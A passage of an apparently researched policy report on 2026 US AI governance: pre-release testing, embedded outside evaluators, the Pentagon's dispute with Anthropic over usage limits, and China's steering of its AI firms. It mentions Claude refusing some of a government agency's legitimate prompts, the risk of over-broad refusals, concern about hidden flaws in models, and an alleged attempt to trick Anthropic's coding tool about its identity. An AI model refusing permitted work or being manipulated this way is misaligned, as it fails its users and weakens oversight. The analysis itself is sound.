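By Anthropic's account, the June weakness would score low on the first point because weaker models already offered the same help. If companies write the standard for their own models, it may be too lenient, and Anthropic has a reason to prefer one that supports its side of the June dispute. Still, an agreed scale would have let both sides argue about something more precise than whether a weakness existed, especially since Anthropic thinks no developer can prevent every weakness.

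Anthropic also promised to lend the government staff and computing power for testing. This would help CAISI keep up, but a tester that relies on a company's engineers and chips may find it harder to tell that company to delay a release.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on a different flaw, that the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody with technical knowledge is in a position to catch its mistakes. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

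The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

| Design | Who tests | Can the government stop a release? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
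| June order and framework | Security agencies, with a classified standard | Not on paper, but it has done so in practice | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, by a fixed deadline | No | The findings and the company's response |
| Anthropic's proposal | Government evaluators, with the company's help | Yes, under a law with clear rules | The rules and the process |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | Independent research centres | It makes the final decision about which models are covered | Criteria for trusted partners |
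| Center for American Progress' proposal | Left to Congress | Yes, temporarily, subject to the courts | Each restriction |

Anthropic's design limits a reckless company most directly but requires the most trust in officials. OpenAI's design is less open to political abuse but would do less to stop a company determined to release a model. The Center for American Progress' time limit is a sensible compromise, since it would let the government act quickly on incomplete evidence without making a mistaken ban permanent.

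### Assessors inside the companies

While Washington argued about vetoes, two companies gave outside evaluators access. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

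In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed set of questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates the power of METR's staff. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't make them leave. METR's staff have no such authority, and no law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to keep hosting them. They can observe and publish their findings, which helps most when someone else is ready to act on them.

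Embedded assessors can, however, see things that a pre-release test misses. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it, perhaps to speed up its own AI research. OpenAI's blueprint acknowledges that tests tied to release may not give governments enough information, and recommends regular outside assessments of internal models and of AI's role in improving AI. Embedded assessors could also provide the quick detection that Fudenberg and Koh's pacing agreements depend on, since METR now has people in both Anthropic and OpenAI. But confidentiality rules may stop them from comparing what they see, and delayed reports are much less useful for this purpose.

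### Would common tests stop companies undercutting each other?

Requiring AI companies to undergo the same test can remove one reason to rush. Suppose two companies finish equally good models on the same day, and a company loses $10 million to its competitor each day that only the competitor's model is on sale. If one company submits to a 30-day review and the other doesn't, it loses $300 million. If both must submit, neither loses money to the other, so both can be careful at little cost.

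A voluntary framework helps only if every serious competitor joins. The best argument for the government's behaviour in June is that its threats made joining more likely, since a company that might have skipped the review must now consider that officials could withdraw its model afterwards. But the threats have to look fair. If a developer believes that officials punish companies they dislike, it will put more effort into its political connections than into its safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals both improve on the present system in this respect, because each would put the same legal requirement on every leading American developer.

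The size of the delay matters too. Anthropic lost 19 days and OpenAI held back its full launch for 12. Neither is long enough for much new safety research, though it gave Anthropic time to train a better filter. And a review before release doesn't stop anyone from training the next model. A company waiting for approval can put its engineers and chips to work on the successor, so tests may change the order in which companies release their models without slowing the race to AGI at all. (The June order did reach into Anthropic's own offices, by barring its foreign employees from the models, but nobody designed it to slow research.)

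Chinese developers remain outside this system however it is designed. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said the framework was never the right tool for leading Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. In the example above, a Chinese company that releases its model on the first day takes customers from both American companies while they wait. American companies therefore share a reason to ask for shorter reviews, as happened before Trump signed the order. A short review with a firm deadline would limit the loss of customers, but it would still need to allow enough time to find serious problems.

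### How the system looks from abroad

The June order showed foreign users that they could lose access to an American model without warning. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they now have to choose between American models that Washington may cut off at any time and domestic or open models, largely from China, that are somewhat less advanced and carry their own risks. A hospital in Brazil that downloads a Chinese model can keep running it whatever Beijing later decides, but it would need Washington's continuing permission to use a rented American one.

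War on the Rocks argues that each unpredictable interruption pushes companies and governments towards Chinese technology, which is close to the frontier, cheaper and increasingly easy to use. The argument is about unpredictability more than testing itself, since foreign customers can plan around a 30-day review that applies to every model but not around a telephone call on a Friday afternoon. War on the Rocks recommends the kind of formal testing body that the June order was written to avoid.

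If testing causes American companies to lose foreign users to Chinese competitors, racing pressure in the United States could increase. American companies would want to release models sooner to win those users back, and officials who see AI as a contest for influence would be more willing to let them, which could lead to less testing of later models.

The order also gives rival governments reason to be uneasy. It offers the US government up to 30 days of exclusive access to models chosen for their hacking ability, and the NSA, which chooses them, also spies on foreign communications. During that time the NSA could use a model to find and repair weaknesses in American networks, or to find and exploit weaknesses in Chinese ones. Other governments could not tell which it was doing, which sharpens the security dilemma. The order mentions restrictions on how the government may use the models,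 but any details in the framework are secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, says that decisions about who may use frontier models are moving out of open politics and into national security.

The withdrawal could have eased any Chinese fears of a reckless race by showing that Washington can restrain American AI companies. The government had stopped a leading company from selling its best product because of a possible danger, at considerable cost to the company. But the order was aimed at foreigners, and when the government first relaxed it, the models went to American companies and agencies. Beijing would more easily see this as the United States keeping a powerful weapon for itself than as the recall of a faulty product. A public order that suspended the models for everyone until Anthropic had fixed a stated problem would have done as much for security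 and looked much less threatening.

The government could publish the steps in the review, the rules for choosing partners and the limits on what the NSA may do with a model, while keeping the test questions and scores classified. This would not help hackers or expose trade secrets. The government could also say whether companies may still give their models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. The institute helped test Fable 5 and is one of the few foreign bodies that can tell other governments from experience whether an American model has been properly checked.

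## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Pre-release testing concerns whether a company may release a model. A government that buys the model must also agree with the company on how it may use the model. In February 2026, more than three months before the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models.

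### A contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of what followed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National security users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms of use than the public version. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

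Anthropic kept two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, which banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses a target and fires without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model running on the Pentagon's systems, so it had to trust the Pentagon to follow them.

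In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

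### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that Claude was essential to the department, which was hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use.

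Amodei refused publicly on February 26. In its statement, Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could safely do.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. That rule would have barred a firm that sold office software to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

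The formal designation followed on March 3. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the day before. On March 4, Michael emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Anthropic estimated that the wider ban could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, while the contract was worth at most $200 million. More than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it.

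### Two courts disagree

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws, one of which requires challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26 and ruled most of them illegal on August 27. The D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war, as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

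| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military technology purchases | A 2018 law on federal technology purchases |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A fair chance afterwards was enough |

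The laws' different wording explains part of the disagreement, but not why the courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from largely the same events.

As of early December, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Judge Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order against doing any business with Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, complaining that the panel's ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would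 probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### The Pentagon's case

Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of Anthropic. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and a supplier that adds its own restrictions takes over part of that decision. If five suppliers did so, a commander might have to follow five sets of rules that no elected official had approved.

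The Pentagon also needs to know that its tools will work in battle. People disagree about where intelligence gathering becomes mass surveillance, or where automated defence becomes autonomous warfare. Michael told Judge Lin's court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. A crew with 60 seconds to stop a missile does not have time to phone for permission. Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty.

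The D.C. Circuit majority relied on incidents in which Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and on a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way.

These incidents look less serious in Judge Lin's account. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The overseas dispute began with a remark an Anthropic executive made to another supplier. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation.

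The government also changed its argument, first warning that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, then saying its real concern was that the company might hide a flaw in a future version. A hidden flaw is harder to rule out because nobody can fully inspect a large AI model. But that applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

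### Anthropic's case

Anthropic did not think Claude could reliably choose targets by itself, and a manufacturer that knows how its product fails has good reason not to sell it for a use in which failure would kill people. Hegseth's lawyers could say whether a weapon that chose its own targets was lawful, but Anthropic's engineers knew more than they did about how often Claude made mistakes.

Anthropic opposed mass surveillance mainly because AI makes possible forms of it that existing law does not address. Officials may lawfully collect scattered facts about where a person goes, what they buy and who they know. AI could combine these facts into a detailed profile of every American, which Congress has never voted to allow. The argument that elected officials should decide the question is weaker when they haven't yet considered it.

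Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that offers to leave is claiming control only over its own part in the work, not over the military. Thayer accepts that a company may decline government business, and Judge Lin accepts that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. They disagree about how far the government may go in acting against a company that refuses.

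Keeping Claude out of subcontractors' military work is defensible if the Pentagon honestly doubts it can rely on the model. Hegseth's order against doing any business with Anthropic is much harder to defend, because a company that could lose most of its customers is not free to refuse the Pentagon. Government lawyers retreated from the order in court. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said military contractors could still use Claude for their other work.

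### How other AI companies responded

*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater". This is not a neutral assessment, since OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's place.

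Staff from rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the punishment would discourage experts from openly discussing how AI could go wrong.

Technology trade associations also supported Anthropic, partly because their members feared the same treatment. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, although its opinion lists 15 outside briefs for the company and one, from Thayer, for the Pentagon. One of the associations, CCIA, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the definition of a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure what might count as one.

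OpenAI's quick agreement shows that one company's refusal can achieve little, since the Pentagon needs only one capable supplier to accept its terms. If four companies could do the work and each independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse is 41 percent. Companies can therefore race each other to loosen their terms as well as to release their models, and the company with the strictest terms is the first to lose the work.

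### Mythos and the National Security Agency

While the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7 and offered it for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. Judge Lin cites news reports from about that time that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. The Pentagon was still defending its designation of Anthropic as a security risk.

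Some accounts also say that the NSA used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, but there is much less evidence for this. Judge Lin mentions the deployment to show that the government still wanted to work with Anthropic, and she cites press reports for it, which are not official confirmation. As she describes them, the reports establish that the agency started using the model, but not what it used the model for.

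The claim is plausible because the NSA is a spy agency and Mythos is so good at hacking, but the NSA could instead have used the model only to protect American systems. The two purposes overlap because Chinese and American networks run some of the same software, so a flaw the NSA finds in one may exist in the other.

If Mythos came with terms like those for Claude Gov, using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks would not have violated either of Anthropic's limits. Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, and the surveillance limit protected only Americans.

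### What the limits could promise a rival

The limit on autonomous weapons was the only one of the two that offered China any reassurance, and it didn't offer much. Anthropic had no way to notice if the Pentagon broke the rule, and the Pentagon could turn to a supplier with different terms. A company's promises about its own product can't guarantee that the United States will not build a certain kind of weapon.

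The Pentagon had worked under both limits for about two years before it decided they were unacceptable. Its policy had changed as AI became more important to its plans, while Anthropic had not tightened its terms. When the D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic emergency relief in April, it cited an active war as a reason not to interfere. A partnership's limits are therefore weakest during a war or crisis, when a rival would most want to rely on them.

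Still, the government did not carry out its threat to commandeer Claude under the Defense Production Act, so Anthropic could keep its promise about its own model. Anthropic's importance also gave it some bargaining power. Trump announced that the government would never do business with the company again, but within two months White House officials were discussing Mythos with Amodei. A smaller company with a less useful model might not have gotten those talks.

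### Making such limits last

A contract could protect a company's right to refuse new terms without leaving the military short of a tool. If the two sides could not agree, the company would keep supplying its existing model on the old terms for a year while the government found a replacement. In return, the government would promise not to treat the refusal itself as a security risk. This would protect the supplier, but any limits in the old terms would end with the old contract. A court might also decline to enforce a government promise not to use its national security powers.

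Before a crisis, a panel of arbitrators with security clearances could settle what the limits mean. In an emergency, the military could act first and justify itself to the panel afterwards, so it would not have to call a supplier during an attack. However, the limits would not bind during an emergency, and an official who disliked them could avoid them by declaring emergencies often.

Someone also has to check whether the military obeys the rules. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. The Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional committee could review them and investigate suspicious patterns. However, more people would then learn about secret operations, and a president could dismiss an inspector general who asked unwelcome questions.

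Anthropic could instead train Claude to refuse the two forbidden uses. Officials would find that harder to ignore than a contract clause, but it would strengthen the argument that persuaded the D.C. Circuit. A model trained to refuse mass surveillance might also refuse a lawful search for one foreign agent. The Pentagon could find some of these mistakes through testing, or avoid them by buying a less restricted model.

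If all the leading companies insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon could not pressure one by threatening to buy from another. But competitors that agree on which sales to refuse may break antitrust law. A few executives would also be setting the country's military policy, which is what the Pentagon originally objected to.

Congress could avoid that objection by writing the limits into law. Because the Pentagon asked for all *lawful* uses, its own contract clause would then apply the limits to every supplier. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability, so Congress could permit a weapon once it had passed demanding tests, for instance by making fewer wrongful strikes than trained crews. Better performance would not solve the problem with surveillance, because a more accurate system is better at watching people. Congress would instead have to limit whose data officials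 may combine and when they need a warrant.

A president who wanted these powers could veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. The law might also make the military give up weapons that China went on to build, and a later Congress could repeal it. Unlike a confidential contract, an American law would be public, so Chinese officials could read it and would notice if Congress repealed it. They could not see a secret legal opinion that reinterpreted the law, so Congress would also have to make the government publish such opinions, even during a war.

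## How China steers its private AI companies

Most of China's leading AI developers, including DeepSeek, are private companies, but the government has so many other ways to influence them that it has little need to own them. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a user of PTT, a Taiwanese internet forum, asked whether DeepSeek's founder would dare to tell the Chinese army which uses of his models were off limits. The user, whose post ChinaTalk translated in *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, assumed that he would not.

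### The government's tools

Researchers disagree on what to call this arrangement. The Cairo Review uses "state steering". Sitaraman and Parek use "state-corporate fusion" for countries whose governments act inside the market through investment funds and state-owned companies. The choice matters because a company that officials merely steer can still have its own aims.

Registration is China's closest equivalent to American pre-release testing. Since 2023, a company has generally had to register a chatbot and pass a security assessment before offering it to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, checks for politically forbidden content and other risks.

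In March 2026 the national legislature passed the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. It promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The middle column of this table draws on Euclera's English translation.

| Tool | What the plan calls for | What officials gain |
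|---|---|---|
| Registration | Stronger algorithm registration, security assessments and risk management throughout a system's life | A say in what reaches the public |
| Computing power | Government purchase and leasing of computing services, with nationwide monitoring and scheduling | Influence over who can train large models |
| Procurement | More government buying of technology developed in China | Rewards for companies that build what the state wants |
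| Investment | A larger role for national venture capital and acquisition funds | Influence as an investor |
| Partnerships | Research groups that join companies with universities and state institutes | Private engineers working on public goals |
| AI Plus | Wider use of AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government | A pull towards practical products |

Computing power may be the strongest of these tools because Chinese developers are short of chips. Under nationwide scheduling, officials would match companies that need computing power with data centres that have spare capacity. The agency that supervises companies owned by the central government has also urged those companies to build more data centres, according to the Cairo Review.

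Local governments are also building computing capacity. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents, which found computing projects and equipment deals worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion), some of them only planned. The buyers included ventures backed by local governments, state-owned engineering groups and universities. Many of the projects relied on Nvidia chips that the United States restricts, which gives the US government some power over a tool that China's government uses to steer its companies.

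Three companies show how the tools combine:

- **Zhipu**, also known as Z.ai, develops the GLM models. In March 2025, funds backed by the city of Hangzhou invested more than 1 billion yuan in it.
- **DeepSeek** fits the plan's goal of an "independent, controllable" supply of hardware and software. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, uses Chinese chips to answer users' requests, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).
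- **Huawei** joined the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a government development zone in an AI project in Wuhan in 2021, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a test of one possible route to AGI.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that leading Chinese developers cover heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power. State investors can wait longer for a return than private ones, which might reduce the pressure on a Chinese company to release a model early. But their support also allows Chinese developers to charge low prices, which take customers from American companies and give those companies another reason to hurry.

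### What the private-economy law protects

Beijing can't treat private companies too harshly, because it credits them with more than 60 percent of China's economic output and 70 percent of its technological innovation. The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 20, 2025, is supposed to reassure them by barring officials from imposing unlawful fines and fees and from applying new rules to past conduct.

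Horsley (2025), in *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law*, found little new in the law. Lawmakers removed a clause that would have made governments report regularly on how they were helping private companies. Companies can sue officials who break the law but are usually reluctant to, because they need to stay on good terms with their regulators.

In July 2021, the government abruptly ordered online tutoring companies to become nonprofits, which wiped out billions of dollars of their market value. It did not have to buy any shares to do this. As Horsley notes, the law now requires compensation when officials break a specific promise to a company, but not when a general change of policy ruins its business. A similar policy change could therefore ruin an AI developer without entitling it to compensation.

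The Communist Party also works inside companies. Brookings' *Will China's private economy promotion law reassure its private sector?* (2025) explains that the first draft of the law gave party organizations the job of political guidance. The draft did not explicitly require companies to set up party committees or give party members a role in major decisions. Much of the party's influence is therefore informal, and a foreign observer cannot tell from the law how strong it is at a particular company.

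The Cairo Review argues that Chinese officials have reason not to nationalize AI laboratories, because a nationalized laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. According to the article, Beijing would probably take harder measures only in exceptional conditions, such as a war over Taiwan, a major accident, or an important company's refusal to follow guidance. Another such condition would be evidence that American companies had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with different priorities. An American partnership that came close to AGI could thus push China into the state-run project that the partnership's supporters hope to avoid.

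### Does China have a single AGI project?

China's policy tools mostly spread chips and researchers around, whereas a crash programme would gather them in one place. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and China's leaders had not made it a national target but wanted AI to raise productivity across the economy. The two writers saw no sign of investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project and thought the race was really between American companies.

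The new plan mostly supports them. It gives a long list of practical uses for AI, but mentions "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" only at the end of a sentence about other technologies, such as AI agents and robots. It also calls for studies of whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a country in the middle of a crash programme would probably have finished already.

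Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite, that AGI is a top priority in the party's increasingly centralized technology planning. It points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry helped found in 2020. CSET describes an elite team there that openly pursues AGI. In an older study of scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, CSET traced the ambition to a 2017 government plan and judged it genuine, although most of the papers dealt with routine uses of AI.

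Both sides could be right, since a government can want AGI without having a single project to build it. The Beijing institute, the Wuhan project and the private companies are following different routes. The state-backed computing projects that Reuters found are spread across the country, and their total value is about 1 percent of what American companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. However, that total excludes secret projects and most projects that don't use restricted Nvidia chips.

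CSET reports that the institute has chosen not to pursue the very large language models that American companies build. If its approach worked with far fewer chips, foreign governments that watched only for huge data centres could miss its progress.

Webster speculates in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a fortified command centre in Beijing might conceal an AGI data centre. He concedes that there is no public evidence of large computing facilities there, but adds that a covert programme would hide such evidence. By that reasoning, a lack of evidence could never count against the theory.

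American observers can also mistake ordinary state research for a response to American policy. On December 23, 2025, a month after President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, China introduced an AI system for scientific research on its national supercomputing network. Chinese engineers had probably started work before they heard of Genesis, because a month is very little time to build such a system, but The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) presented it as an answer to the American programme.

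The public evidence therefore suggests that China is backing several AI efforts rather than running a single crash programme. It is a weaker guide to what Beijing will do next, because much of the best argument for this view was made in 2025, before governments saw from Mythos how useful a frontier model could be to hackers.

### How close the companies are to the military

The Cairo Review wrote in June 2026 that there was no evidence of deep involvement by Chinese AI laboratories in the country's military industry. The joint House report, published in November, challenges that judgement with military purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises them:

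| Date | Models the military asked for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | An office network |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | A command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax's models | Writing software and building AI agents on a network with no internet access |
| July 2, 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
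| July 10, 2026 | DeepSeek | A training centre for cyber operations, including "intelligent attack" |

These records show what the army wanted to buy, but they do not prove that the companies helped. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek. All these developers publish model weights, so the army can download a model and run it on its own computers without asking anyone, much as Airbnb does with Qwen for customer support.

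The committees' evidence about Zhipu is different because it involves direct contact. People associated with a cyber intelligence unit of the Chinese army visited the company's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what was discussed. A Chinese investigator could make a similar case by counting American intelligence officers' visits to AI companies in San Francisco.

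Three Georgetown researchers reviewed thousands of Chinese military procurement documents and found that the military was testing AI for uses including autonomous vehicles and cyber operations. They concluded in Foreign Affairs, Hvylya reports, that the United States needed closer partnerships with its AI companies and fewer public quarrels with them.

On the public record, American developers are closer to their armed forces than Chinese ones. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract and, according to the Cairo Review, engineers working inside the NSA. But the American record is much fuller, partly because of Anthropic's lawsuits. A Chinese company in the same position would be unlikely to sue the army, so outsiders might never learn that it had tried to refuse.

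### Two governments, one suspicion

The Cairo Review's central objection to closer ties between governments and AI companies is that the United States and China each see the other's ties as proof of militarization. American analysts conclude from China's steering of its private laboratories that the state effectively owns them. The NSA's use of Anthropic's models has led Chinese analysts to conclude that Washington will not let a company's values limit its military power. Both governments are trying to manage a technology with commercial, scientific and potential military uses.

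| Event | What a suspicious rival concludes | A less alarming explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA uses Mythos | American AI companies are making cyber weapons | The NSA also has to protect American networks |
| The US government makes Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 | Washington is keeping the best AI for itself | Officials were afraid that hackers would misuse it |
| Hangzhou's funds invest in Zhipu | Zhipu is a state laboratory | The city wants jobs and growth |
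| China's army asks for DeepSeek | DeepSeek works for the army | The army can download the model without its help |

This is the security dilemma applied to partnerships, and it affects safety measures as well as weapons. To test a model for dangerous cyber abilities, a government needs experts in cyberattacks, many of whom work for spy agencies.

Companies make the suspicion worse when they compare AI to nuclear weapons or call for both safety and an American lead over China. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese officials who believe that Washington and its AI companies are already intertwined can take such comparisons as a sign of what the US government intends. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has rejected the nuclear comparison, pointing out that his company's chips are also used in video games and medical imaging. He has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but he is right that they have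 civilian uses.

The objection has limits. Some of the suspicion may be correct, since the NSA does spy on China and the Chinese army does want AI for cyberattacks. Keeping governments away from AI companies could also leave one side weaker. Pei-Shiue Hsieh, a Taiwanese defence analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, compares restraint by American companies to the treaty that once stopped the United States from building intermediate-range missiles while China built many of them. If Hsieh is right, the United States needs military ties with its AI companies however Beijing interprets them, and can at most make its other partnerships look different from the military ones.

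When Washington labels Chinese companies as military, Beijing can respond quickly. In June 2026, about two weeks after Washington added several Chinese companies to a military list, Beijing put export controls on 10 American companies and other organisations and barred government purchases from 46 companies, according to NTU's *China adds 10 US companies to export control list* (2026).

### What Chinese analysts said about Anthropic

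Many Chinese commentators enjoyed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company had banned Chinese-controlled companies from using its models and campaigned for limits on chip sales to China, and now its own government was calling it a security risk. TMTPost, a business and technology site, concluded that AGI has no "neutral zone" and that idealists who try to balance commerce and ethics will be crushed.

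American officials have long warned that Chinese law can force companies to help the army and the intelligence services. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) surveyed Chinese articles and found analysts asking why anyone should trust American AI if Washington could compel access too. The researcher Gao Lingyun called "national security" a political tool for making companies serve the government's interests.

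Other writers were more sympathetic or more worried. A column in Guancha, a nationalist news site, argued that Anthropic fears powerful AI in anyone's hands, so it draws red lines for both China and the Pentagon. Experts quoted in Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* warned that rushing AI into lethal weapons could start an arms race and urged governments to agree on limits. In 2025, Peking University's Zhu Qichao had already asked in the party's main newspaper who would be responsible when an AI weapon made a mistake.

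Published Chinese commentary is an imperfect guide to what the country's leaders think. The Atlantic Council points out that it suits Beijing to portray American AI policy as chaotic and American military AI as dangerous. Still, officials who read these articles every day may come to believe them.

Chinese reactions to the June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 focused more on access than on weapons. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), in the state-run China Daily, compared the American order to Cold War tactics and called such controls "naive and futile". One Chinese AI company declared that frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people, according to Fortune (2026), which added that the ban might vindicate China's push for self-sufficiency. These reactions don't show that Beijing saw the withdrawal as a military move, but the withdrawal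 gave Chinese officials a good reason to depend less on American technology.

### The accusation against six companies

On September 8, 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. In their joint advisory (2026), the agencies described distillation as legitimate in itself but objected to the scale and the methods, which included using middlemen known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' bans on users in China.

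The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in millions of exchanges. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

The agencies say DeepSeek copied models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may have mixed up the dates or combined several campaigns. The error is a reason to want to see the underlying evidence, though it does not clear DeepSeek.

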